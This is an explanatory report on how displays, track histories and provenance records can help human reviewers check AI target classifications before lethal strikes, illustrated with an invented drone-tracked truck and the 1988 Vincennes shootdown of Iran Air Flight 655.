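# Interfaces for Reviewing AI Target Classifications Before Lethal Force

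## What the reviewer is asked to check

Armed forces collect more imagery, radar data and intercepted communications than people could examine unaided, so they use software to sort it. Some of these programs pick out vehicles, aircraft, buildings and people and give each a label, or classification, such as "missile launcher" or "civilian truck". The label often comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, which equals the chance that the label is right only if the developers have calibrated the system well. Software that organises such information for a person making a decision, or advises that person, is called a decision-support system. One example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. In the 2026 war with Iran, it merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's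 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

When an AI's classification could lead to lethal force, a person often has to approve it first. This reviewer can accept the classification, reject it or send it back for more information. Reviewers usually see a screen rather than the object itself, so what the screen shows determines which mistakes they could catch.

In an invented case, a drone watches a truck for 40 minutes. The truck visits a depot and drives on, and then the drone loses sight of it. Six minutes later, the drone sees a truck standing beside a house, and the software treats it as the same vehicle. The system labels it a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 0.91, and passes the label to a reviewer. The example leaves open whether the label is right, and the reviewer does not know.

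### From sensor data to authorisation

The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) divides the pursuit of a target that may soon move or vanish into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The software's work and the human decisions that follow it fit a slightly different sequence: detection, tracking, classification, nomination, human review and authorisation.

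In detection, a program marks part of an image or a radar return as an object. On the drone's video, it draws a box around the truck in each frame. Tracking joins these boxes into a track, the series of detections that the system treats as one object. The program predicts where the truck should be in the next frame, looks for a box near that spot with a similar appearance, and adds it to the track. After a six-minute gap, the predicted position is of little use, and the program has to rely on appearance or on the absence of any other truck nearby. Under US doctrine, staff who lose track continuity will probably have to repeat the "fix" step, in which they locate and identify the object, and perhaps the "find" step as well. By that standard, the truck beside the house needs a fresh identification.

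Classification compares the object with patterns that the program learned from labelled examples. A typical classifier computes a score for every label and assigns the label with the highest score. The US Department of Defense defines positive identification as an identification derived from observing and analysing the target's characteristics, whether by eye, by electronic signals or by other physical means. Doctrine also requires combat identification, a characterisation accurate enough to support a decision to engage. A classifier's score is at most one input to either. Doctrine places positive identification before tracking, but software can classify and track at the same time, so a label may attach to a track early and stay there while the evidence changes.

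Nomination turns a labelled object into a proposed target. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and point out that both can be wrong in the same way and to the same degree. The error has different consequences in each. A truck labelled "missile launcher" on an analyst's map is information the analyst may or may not use, but the same label at the top of a list of proposed strikes is close to a recommendation to kill whoever is in the truck.

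People then take over, at least formally. US doctrine requires staff to validate the target before approval by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Combat identification continues after the order to engage because the scene can change, for example if someone walks out of the house. In practice the steps overlap. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete "find" and "fix" almost at once, with a much shorter approval process, and the reviewer may then see the products of several stages on one display.

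Errors can enter at every stage. The table applies this to the truck.

| Stage | An error that a good display could reveal | An error likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The box surrounds a shadow or a parked trailer | The software never marked the people in the yard, and the display shows only marked objects |
| Tracking | The truck beside the house differs in length or colour from the one at the depot | Two trucks of the same model changed places during the gap |
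| Classification | The "launch tube" is a load of drainpipes, plain at full resolution | The training images contained no local trucks of this type |
| Nomination | The depot visit counts twice, once towards the label and again towards the threat ranking | The database entry for the depot is years old and carries no date |
| Human review | The reviewer approved without opening the footage, as a second reviewer can see from the log | The reviewer looked only for evidence that fitted the label |
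| Authorisation | The summary for the commander leaves out the six-minute gap | The scene at the house changed after the last image |

Several of the hidden errors are in material from outside the drone's footage, so the reviewer can't find them by studying the footage more closely. Old database entries are a real danger. In 2019, an analyst flagged changes at the site of a school in Minab, Iran, but the note went unseen before the February 2026 strike on the school, according to a Los Angeles Times report recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

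Errors also build on one another. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, illustrates this with a fictional account of a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. An algorithm flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area, and a machine translation of its owner's text message contains the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure. Registration data connect the phone to a 30-year-old man, and a scoring system rates him seven out of ten, the threshold for treating him as a member of the opposing army. By the time a drone films people loading crates, the analyst is interpreting the footage in light of everything before it. Because the story is invented, it cannot show how often this happens, but it does show how a reviewer who checks only the last image may miss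 a doubtful earlier step, in this case the translation.

### Replay, provenance and explanation

Designers offer reviewers three kinds of help, and people often speak of them as if they were one.

A reviewer uses a replay to check what the object did. The replay shows the track history (the positions, speeds, altitudes and events recorded for a track) in time order, usually sped up. A reviewer who replays the truck's track sees the depot, the gap and the house. But a replay displays whatever the tracking software assembled. If the software joined two trucks into one track, and the display draws a smooth line across the missing six minutes, the reviewer sees a single journey that neither truck made.

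The reviewer can check where a label came from in the provenance record, which lists the sensors, data, software versions and human edits that produced the classification. For the truck, it might show that the label rests on a single frame from before the gap, or that somebody entered the depot as a military site four years ago. The record can reveal a stale or secondhand source, but it can't show that the label is correct, since up-to-date data and a properly documented model can still produce a wrong answer.

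An explanation is meant to show why the model chose one label over another. It may be a heat map that colours the parts of the image with the most influence on the result, or a list of evidence for and against the label. If the heat map is brightest over the long cylinders on the truck's bed, the reviewer knows to look there, but the cylinders may still be pipes. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes a more modest version in its mock-up of a display for a submarine officer. Each vessel has a box with its distance, its classification and the confidence of that classification. When the software cannot tell whether a ship is civilian or military, the display shows the confidence for both labels and warns that the classifier needs the officer's help. This shows the officer how strong the competing label is, which a single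 score such as 0.91 would not, but it does not explain why the two scores are so close.

A tool from outside targeting shows how reviewers can use different aids for different checks. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a web application for people who have carried out a simulated building task with an AI agent. It shows synchronised videos from the human's and the agent's viewpoints beside a mission timeline, a context document and a chat window connected to a language model. In the worked example, a person watching the video notices that the agent kept chopping wood when there was already enough for the whole house. The video doesn't explain why, so the person asks in the chat which phase of its decision tree the agent was in.

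A targeting reviewer who confuses the aids may be unable to resolve their doubt. Even a good heat map won't help them decide whether the two trucks are the same vehicle, because that question is about the track. If they suspect instead that drainpipes misled the classifier, replaying the whole journey won't show them what it responded to.

A careful reviewer of the truck would want to know at least the following:

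- What connects the truck at the depot with the truck beside the house, apart from the software's match? Were other trucks on the road during the gap?
- Did the label first appear before or after those six minutes, and has it changed since?
- Which features of the image led to "missile launcher", and which label came second?
- Who classed the depot as military, if anyone did, and when? Did the drone see anything loaded there?
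- Does a second sensor support the label independently, or does every source go back to the same video?
- How often has this system been right when it gave a score near 0.91 to vehicles of this kind, in terrain like this?
- Who is in the house, and how recent is the last look at it?
- How much time is there, and could the drone make another pass?

The three aids together do not cover everything on this list. Only new surveillance can show who is in the house now, and the system's past accuracy has to be measured on many earlier labels that someone later confirmed or refuted.

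### Failing in either direction

A reviewer who has all the evidence can still go wrong by trusting the system too much. Automation bias means following a system's advice when available evidence shows that it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its two usual forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect guidance, as when the reviewer approves "missile launcher" with the drainpipes in plain view. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, as when the reviewer never looks for a gap because no warning about one appeared. A reviewer who approves a wrong label because the screen held nothing to contradict it was given too little evidence and has not shown automation bias, so training in critical thinking will not help.

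Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a reviewer rejects a system's correct advice because it comes from a machine. It can look like the safer mistake only when the system advises a strike, since rejecting that advice prevents the strike. If the system correctly labels a vehicle a civilian truck and a suspicious reviewer overrules it, the resulting strike kills the driver.

The US warship Vincennes' shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988 has been used as an example both of rejecting good advice and of trusting a system too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgement. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, blames over-trust in Aegis and a poor display that gave controllers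 the impression that the airliner was descending towards them. These accounts conflict over what advice the crew received. If Puscas is right about the display, the mistake concerned the aircraft's path, and a plot of its altitude over the preceding minutes is directly relevant.

It is unclear whether reviewers more often accept a classifier's labels too readily or reject them too readily. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence from military settings, that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets, and that these scholars pay little attention to aversion. An experiment that Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying heavily on a single study. The uncertainty matters for design because a remedy for one failing can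 worsen the other. A banner reminding reviewers that the classifier makes mistakes may lead them to reject more of its wrong labels but also more of its right ones.

Better classifiers do not remove the difficulty. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row is poorly prepared to notice a wrong one.

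Scrutiny has to mean checking evidence in a way that separates wrong classifications from right ones, which is more exact than care or caution. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 labels, ten of them wrong. One reviewer works slowly and rejects 30 labels, of which three are wrong. That is 30 per cent of the wrong labels (3 of 10) and 30 per cent of the right ones (27 of 90), no better than rejecting labels at random. Another reviewer rejects ten labels, of which eight are wrong. That is 80 per cent of the wrong labels and about 2 per cent of the right ones. The second reviewer has exercised scrutiny, even if the first spent three times as long and looked much stricter.

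### Real judgement or the look of it

Supporters of review interfaces argue that a reviewer who has only a label and a number has no grounds for saying yes or no, which makes the human decision a formality. Puscas calls interfaces critical to human control because they let operators monitor a system and intervene when other safeguards falter or when events overturn the plan. Good design can directly improve situation awareness, whose three levels are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the truck example, the reviewer would notice the gap, understand that it puts the vehicle's identity in doubt, and foresee who might be near the house when a weapon arrives. On this view, track histories and explanations give the reviewer a basis for saying no. Puscas warns, however, that displays that explain an AI system add complexity of their own,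 which can weaken the control they are meant to strengthen.

Critics doubt that reviewers will use the evidence a system shows them when they make a decision. In the fictional kill chain from Airwars, the system logs the items behind the man's score, and the analyst is required to review them. The analyst has three minutes, reads some of the items, skips the rest and confirms the score. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system frames its recommendations can make people more inclined to accept them, even when the whole decision formally rests with a human. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) urges caution about the word "support" itself, because it implies a benefit to human judgement that the software may not deliver.

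Much of this dispute is about time. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system generates fifty in a day. If each of the fifty came with 40 minutes of footage, as the truck did, watching it all at normal speed would take more than 33 hours for each day's targets. At three minutes each, it would take two and a half hours. Critics fear that under that pressure the interface improves the paperwork more than the decision. The log would show that the reviewer opened the replay, the provenance record and the heat map before approving the strike, but an investigator reading it later could not tell whether the reviewer had checked anything.

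## What must be recorded for a review to be possible

A reviewer can question the six-minute gap in the truck's track only if the software recorded it. If the software stored an unbroken line, or only the final label and its score, no display can recover the missing evidence. Armed forces therefore have to decide what to record before they design a screen, and official rules give them only general guidance.

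### What official rules require

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons that carry out some targeting functions by themselves. It requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on system status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off, so that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets. But "system status" most naturally means things like the software's mode or whether a sensor has failed, so an interface could meet all three requirements without showing where a truck classified as a target had been.

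Another clause comes closer to requiring a provenance record, since designers must use, as appropriate, technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that this language was new and linked it to deep learning, whose systems are often hard to explain. The directive does not specify who the relevant personnel are. They could be reviewers with three minutes to decide or auditors who examine the system months later.

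The directive incorporates the department's AI principles. One of these, headed "traceable", covers the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind an AI capability. A contractor could arguably comply by documenting how it trained the truck classifier, without storing anything about how the classifier labelled a particular truck. The 2012 directive also required the interface to provide "traceable feedback on system status" (DoD, 2012), but the 2023 version changed "traceable" to "transparent", removing the only word in the clause that suggested keeping a history.

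NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar principle, "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The principle covers military AI in general, so it applies to intelligence software as well as weapons, but it does not specify what a system should store about an individual object.

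At the United Nations, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement, and the wording changed several times in 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Under the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" and should provide understandable interfaces. They must also have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. Investigators would need a record to do this, but the draft does not describe one.

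Traceability was not in the December draft but was in the text by July. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes one paragraph of the July draft as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons function. Some governments did not accept these as agreed legal terms. On 3 September the group's chair added wording to clarify them, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus the next day. When the chair presented it to a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and expected effects. He also mentioned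 measures to reduce risk but did not name automation bias.

The report is not binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the review conference told the experts to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

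The US and UN texts also may not cover the software that labelled the truck. The directive applies to "semi-autonomous" weapon systems, including those that identify potential targets and present them to an operator who makes the choice. It excludes anything that is not a weapon system, so a classifier that only feeds an analyst's map may fall outside it. The UN report covers combinations of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that, read literally, this could include part of a sensor network simply because it can contribute to those functions. Whether the rules apply to a classifier could then depend on what someone has connected it to.

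None of these texts appears to require a replay before an engagement. The directive does not require one, and NATO's principle is too general to imply one. The December 2025 UN draft does not mention replay, and neither did the chair when he outlined the final report. A force that wants its reviewers to have replay must write it into its own contracts and procedures, along with a list of what the system has to store.

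### The contents of a usable record

The table lists what a reviewer would need, with the truck as the example.

| Field | What the system should store | What the reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor segments | Full-resolution clips from the moments when the label appeared or changed, from both sides of every gap, and from the latest look | Whether the "launch tube" is a load of drainpipes |
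| Time stamps and clock error | When the sensor made each observation, when it reached the system, and how far the sensor's clock may be off | Whether a radar return and a video frame show the same moment |
| Positions with uncertainty | Each position, its margin of error, and whether a sensor observed it or the software predicted it | Whether the truck entered the depot or stopped on the road outside |
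| Track joins and splits | Every decision to link or divide tracks, with the strength of the match and the next-best candidate | Whether another truck matched almost as well |
| Model version | The version of the classifier, the labels it can give and its threshold for each | Whether past accuracy figures apply to this version |
| Scores over time | The score for every label at each update, and the frames behind it | Whether 0.91 was steady or a single peak |
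| Outside intelligence | The source, and the dates on which someone observed, entered and last checked the information | Whether anyone has confirmed lately that the depot is military |
| Human edits | Who changed what, when and why, with the old value kept | Whether the software or an analyst decided that the two trucks were one |

Small errors in time and position can change what the truck appears to have done. If the drone's clock runs two seconds ahead of a radar's, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will appear in two places about 33 metres apart. Software that combines data from the two sensors may then match the radar return to the vehicle behind. A drone calculates an object's position from its own position and the angle of its camera, so an error of half a degree in that angle moves the result by about 44 metres at a distance of five kilometres. If the depot's fence stands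 20 metres from a public road, the truck may have stayed on the road even if the map shows it inside the fence.

The record must include each track's score history because systems differ in how they combine scores from many frames into one number. A run of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91 suggests that the classifier responded to the same thing in every frame. If the scores were 0.35, 0.91 and 0.40, something in a single frame, perhaps a shadow, would be a more likely cause of the high score. If the software keeps only the highest score a track has ever received, the reviewer sees 0.91 in both cases.

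The list of available labels matters for a similar reason. A classifier whose only labels are "missile launcher", "tank" and "car" cannot output "truck carrying pipes". It may give "missile launcher" a high score because the other labels fit even worse, and a reviewer who sees only the winning label cannot tell that this happened.

Each entry should record when the event happened and when the system received the information about it. Suppose a second drone's footage arrives ten minutes after the approval and shows that these were different trucks. If the software overwrites the old track with the corrected one, an investigator will find a record in which the trucks were always separate and will wonder why the reviewer missed it. Late footage that supports the label can also make a weak decision look well founded.

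Most of these fields take up so little storage that size is a poor reason to leave them out. Tracking a truck for 40 minutes at 30 positions a second produces 72,000 positions, or about 14 megabytes at 200 bytes each. Video of the same period at five megabits a second takes about 1.5 gigabytes. That much video is manageable for one truck but much harder to handle for thousands of tracks at once, or for an aircraft with a weak satellite link. It makes sense to keep the small fields for every track and be more selective about video clips.

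### How two trucks exchange identities

The entry on joins and splits records guesses that most displays present as facts. A tracker infers from position and appearance that two detections belong to one truck. It draws a search area around each predicted position and ignores detections outside that area. It scores each remaining match by how poorly the detection fits, then picks the set of matches with the lowest total score, usually allowing each detection to join only one track.

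The method is usually reliable from one video frame to the next, because the truck has hardly moved, but it is less reliable after a gap. Suppose the tracker knows the truck's position to within 5 metres and its speed to within 3 metres per second, both as standard deviations. If the truck keeps to its course, the uncertainty in its position after *t* seconds is √(5² + (3*t*)²) metres. That is about 6 metres after one second and about 1,080 metres after six minutes. After six minutes, a tracker that searches within three standard deviations will accept a truck more than three kilometres from the predicted position. Real trucks also turn and stop, so the true uncertainty is larger.

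Two similar vehicles that disappear together cause a different problem. Imagine that the truck from the depot and a farm truck drive behind a line of trees, and that two trucks come out on the far side. The tracker works out these costs:

| | First truck to emerge | Second truck to emerge |
|---|---|---|
| Truck from the depot | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Farm truck | 4.1 | 5.2 |

The total cost is 4.0 + 5.2 = 9.2 if the trucks kept their order and 5.0 + 4.1 = 9.1 if they changed places. The tracker picks the lower total and so treats the trucks as having changed places, even though the depot truck's own best match was the first truck to emerge. In many trackers, a cost is the negative logarithm of a likelihood. If that is true here, and both orders were equally plausible beforehand, a difference of 0.1 gives odds of about 1.1 to 1, so the tracker's choice is about 52 per cent likely to be right.

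If the choice is wrong, the two tracks have swapped identities. The software attaches the depot visit and the label "missile launcher" to a track number, so both are now assigned to the farm truck. The other truck continues under the farm truck's number and history. Each track still looks complete, and a reviewer checking either one for breaks may find only a gap of a few seconds, when the truck was behind some trees. They could have recognised the risk from the 52 per cent figure, but it is available only if the record includes the rejected pairing and its score.

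A tracker can also exchange two vehicles' track numbers while both are in plain view. When one truck overtakes another, the detector may briefly draw a single box around both. The tracker then merges the two tracks and must assign the old number to one of the trucks when they separate. Some trackers keep several possible pairings and choose between them after later frames arrive, which often prevents a wrong match. However, this lets the software change a track's history after a reviewer has looked at it, so the record should keep the earlier version and the time of the change.

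Classifying the object again after every doubtful join would limit the effect of a wrong match. If the software classifies the truck beside the house as a "missile launcher" from new images alone, the label no longer depends on the match. If the score drops to 0.3, the reviewer has a specific reason to doubt that it is the same truck, provided the software doesn't average the new score with the old ones.

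### Observed and predicted positions

Many trackers keep producing positions for an object while it is out of sight, which radar engineers call coasting. At 30 positions a second, a tracker that coasted through the six-minute gap would add 10,800 positions to the truck's track, none of them from a sensor. These predictions show the drone's crew where to look, but they are only projected from earlier observations, so they cannot count as new evidence about the truck.

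Software may also fill a gap afterwards. Once the tracker has matched the truck beside the house to the truck from the depot, it can draw the most likely path between the two sightings. That path looks more convincing than a forward prediction because it ends where a truck was found, but it can be accurate only if the match is correct.

Each position therefore needs a mark that shows whether a sensor observed it, the tracker predicted it, or the software filled it in later. The mark must stay with the position when one system passes the track to another. If an export file keeps only time, latitude and longitude, the next program receives 10,800 estimated positions that look exactly like measurements, and no display can tell them apart. The record doesn't need to specify how a display should show the difference.

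Mixing measured and estimated positions also distorts other calculations. A program that searches for suspicious behaviour might report that the truck passed a military compound when the only points near the compound are on a straight line the software drew across the gap. Another might calculate a steady speed of 50 kilometres an hour for a period when the truck could have been parked, loading or somewhere else. These results can feed a threat ranking that doesn't show they rely on estimated positions.

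In the worst case, the drone's system sends its predicted position to a regional network, and the network sends it back as a report from an outside source. The drone's system now appears to have two sources that agree. If each has an error of 10 metres, software that treats them as independent will calculate a combined error of about 7 metres, but the real error is still 10 metres because the second source is a copy of the first. To catch this, the software has to trace each report to its original sensor. This would also answer one of the reviewer's questions about the truck, which is whether the second source independently supports the label.

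### How the gap changes the score

The reviewer sees a score of 0.91 and a truck beside a house. Even if the classifier is well calibrated, a score computed from images taken before the gap applies to the truck that visited the depot. The reviewer still has to judge how likely it is that the truck beside the house is the same one.

A reviewer can use the record of the join to estimate the chance that the truck at the house is the one from the depot. Suppose the record shows that four similar trucks, including the one from the depot, were near enough to have reached the house, and that nothing except appearance favours any of them. The odds that it is the same truck start at 1 to 3. Suppose also that, in tests, the software found a match this close seven times as often for two images of the same truck as for images of two different trucks. Multiplying the odds by seven gives 7 to 3, or a chance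 of 0.7.

Next, suppose that if it is some other truck, the chance that it is a launcher is 0.20. The reviewer can combine the two possibilities by weighting each by its probability:

P(launcher) = 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.637 + 0.060 ≈ 0.70

The chance that the label is wrong has risen from 9 per cent to about 30 per cent. The increase comes entirely from the gap, not from any change in the truck or mistake by the classifier. A smooth replay line with "0.91" beside it would hide this extra doubt.

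The result depends mostly on the match. The 0.20 chance that a different truck is a launcher is high for an area where launchers are rare, and if it were only 0.01, the total would fall to about 0.64. The number of candidate trucks and how distinctive the vehicle is matter more. If the truck is a common model, and a match this close is only twice as likely for the same truck as for a different one, the odds of a correct match become 2 to 3, and its probability falls to 0.4. The chance that the truck is a launcher is then 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.6 × 0.20, or about 0.48.

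The calculation would be wrong if the 0.91 came only from images taken beside the house. The label would then describe the truck the reviewer is looking at, and the gap would cast doubt only on the link to the depot, which may be part of the case for a strike. If the score came from images taken both before and after the gap, neither calculation would be right, and the classifier would have to score the two sets separately. A reviewer can tell which of these situations applies only if the record shows which frames produced the score.

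In practice, the inputs would rarely be this neat. Staff may not know how many trucks were on the road, and the software's matching scores may be poorly calibrated. If the chance of a correct match is between 0.5 and 0.8, the chance of "launcher" is between about 0.56 and 0.77. That range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure of 0.70, and it gives the reviewer a reason to request another drone pass, since a clear view of a number plate or a dented door could settle the match.

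### How a record can fail the reviewer

The raw data may be gone by the time a reviewer needs them. An aircraft with limited bandwidth may send compressed video, or only small pictures of the objects it has detected, and keep the originals on board until newer footage overwrites them. Compression can remove the detail that distinguishes a pipe from a launch tube. The reviewer may then see a worse image than the classifier used and have no reliable way to challenge the label. One remedy is for the system to lock the relevant clips and request the full-resolution frames as soon as an object becomes a proposed target. If the frames cannot arrive in time, the display should show that they are missing, because a reviewer may otherwise assume the compressed image is the best one available.

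Old intelligence is harder to spot, because it can acquire a new date. Suppose an analyst classed the depot as military four years ago, and last month someone copied the entry into a new database. If the record keeps only the date of the latest change, the entry appears to be a month old. Copying can also make one source look like several. Three databases may list the depot as military because two of them took the information from the third. The record therefore needs the date and source of the original observation as well as the date of entry. Dates can only warn the reviewer. They would have shown that information about the school site in Minab was old, but someone would still have had to look at the site again.

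A record can also be complete but useless to the reviewer. Engineers often design logs for investigators, who have months to work and can write programs to search them, while the reviewer may have three minutes. A file with 72,000 positions and a score for every label at every update contains the answers to most questions about the truck, but the reviewer can't read it in that time. The file may also be on a network they can't reach, or contain intelligence they aren't cleared to see. Such a system could arguably meet the US requirement for auditable data sources and provide what investigators would need under the UN draft, yet not help the reviewer before the strike.

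To serve both readers, the software needs to build an index as events happen. Each label should link directly to the frames that produced it, each join to the images on either side, and each item of intelligence to its source. Designers can then set and test a time limit, for example that a reviewer on an ordinary workstation with a slow connection can open the frame behind a label within five seconds. If security rules hide a source from the reviewer, the record can at least show that the source exists, how old it is and whether someone with access has checked it. Otherwise the reviewer may mistake a label that depends on secret information for one that the visible evidence supports.

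Finally, a record may accurately preserve a false input. The Department of Defense's directive lists spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. If an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals, the drone may calculate the wrong position for itself and everything it films. The record will then contain thousands of consistent, time-stamped, incorrect positions. If the object is an inflatable decoy, every frame will show something that looks like a launcher. Mistakes by the force's own staff, such as setting a clock to the wrong time zone or mistranslating a message, have the same effect.

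Digital signatures can reveal whether anyone has altered a record since the system wrote it, but not whether the record was true to begin with. To check that, the reviewer needs evidence from sources that would not fail in the same way as the original. A camera that recognises a bridge can check a position from satellite navigation. A thermal image may reveal that a supposed launcher has no warm engine, though a real launcher parked for hours would not have one either. If every source depends on the same navigation signal, the record should show this, so that the reviewer does not count five reports as five independent confirmations.

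## Showing what a tracked object has done

On 3 July 1988, the US warship Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas in southern Iran, and killed all 290 people aboard. Several of the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had recorded a steady climb. The disaster led the US Navy to develop displays that show a track's history as well as its current state, and to test them with experienced officers.

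### Three versions of one flight

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes came from Aegis, the combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them on the crew's screens. The table lists separately what Aegis recorded, what the screens showed and what key crew members believed. Distances are in nautical miles, each about 1.85 kilometres.

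| | Recorded | Displayed | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A continuous climb to 13,500 feet | The correct current figure on individual consoles, but no live altitude on the large shared screens | Descending, at about 7,800 feet in several accounts |
| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | The correct current figure on consoles | 445 knots in one operator's account |
| Identity | One transponder code, in a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use | An "F-14" tag that a crew member had attached | An Iranian F-14 |
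| Route | Inside an air corridor 20 miles wide, just over 3 miles from its centre | The corridor as a single line | Off the path that airliners normally flew |

The "F-14" label came from a signal that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft. The ship's identification supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and used a separate instrument to read replies from its transponder, a radio device that answers a query with a code. The instrument accepted replies only from an area that the operator had to move by hand, and he left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. It picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced an F-14, and a colleague tagged the track. Aegis's main track file never contained the military code, so a provenance record linking the label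 to its source signal could have exposed the mistake.

This also helps reconcile the conflicting accounts of the Vincennes given earlier. Kahn and colleagues credited Aegis with the correct identification, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and left that to people. The display did have serious gaps, as Puscas argued, but the crew put too much trust in one another's reports, rather than in Aegis. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

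When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who sat at one of the consoles, wrongly reported aloud that it was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and relied on his adviser for the air picture. By Crowe's account, the captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

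The crew's later memories differed widely from the tapes. One operator recalled the aircraft descending from 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away to 7,800 feet at 10 miles. The tapes show that it climbed from 8,400 to 12,950 feet between those points. Some of these memories may have formed after the event. The inquiry found that another crew member's figure of 7,800 feet matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreck was falling. Testimony is therefore an imperfect guide to what the crew believed before they fired, although several of them recalled hearing about a descent before then.

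The control room also had the correct history in the crew's radio warnings. Over about three minutes, these gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet. Anyone who had written these figures down would have seen that the aircraft was climbing.

### Would a track history have prevented the attack?

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) argues that the crew missed the climb because the display offered "no historical trace" of it. The read-out showed 11,230 feet when the aircraft was 16 miles away and 12,950 feet when it was 10 miles away. At the aircraft's speed, those readings were about 57 seconds apart. To notice the climb, an officer had to remember the first number for almost a minute during a gun battle, then subtract it from the second. A plotted line of the altitude would have made the climb obvious.

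The inquiry put more weight on stress. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new data to fit. The investigators also thought the coordinator might have misread his console or called out distances that others took for altitudes. A history plot would help prevent a misreading, but would help less if someone was already explaining away the evidence.

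Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one item would have been decisive. The aircraft had left an airfield that the military also used, it was flying straight at the ship, and nobody aboard had answered the warnings. Crowe argued that a hostile aircraft could have attacked even at 13,000 feet. If he was right, a track history could have corrected the crew's belief that the aircraft was descending without stopping the ship from firing.

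A better plot on the adviser's console might also have gone unread, since he did not look at the correct altitude already displayed there. This is an argument for putting such information where senior officers are already looking. The investigators recommended that the Navy consider an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe added that it should examine an indication of "ascending" or "descending". The investigators also recommended looking for a way to make the transponder instrument follow the selected track.

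The false altitude persisted after the attack. The ship reported that day that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe, in his first public account, said the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's report found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that when Fogarty's findings came out, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices that display critical information about approaching targets.

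### The TADMUS display

The Navy also started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers first measured how experienced officers performed with simulated versions of their existing displays. Six pairs, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Hutchins and colleagues report that the pairs made an average of 14 tactically significant errors and took only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required.

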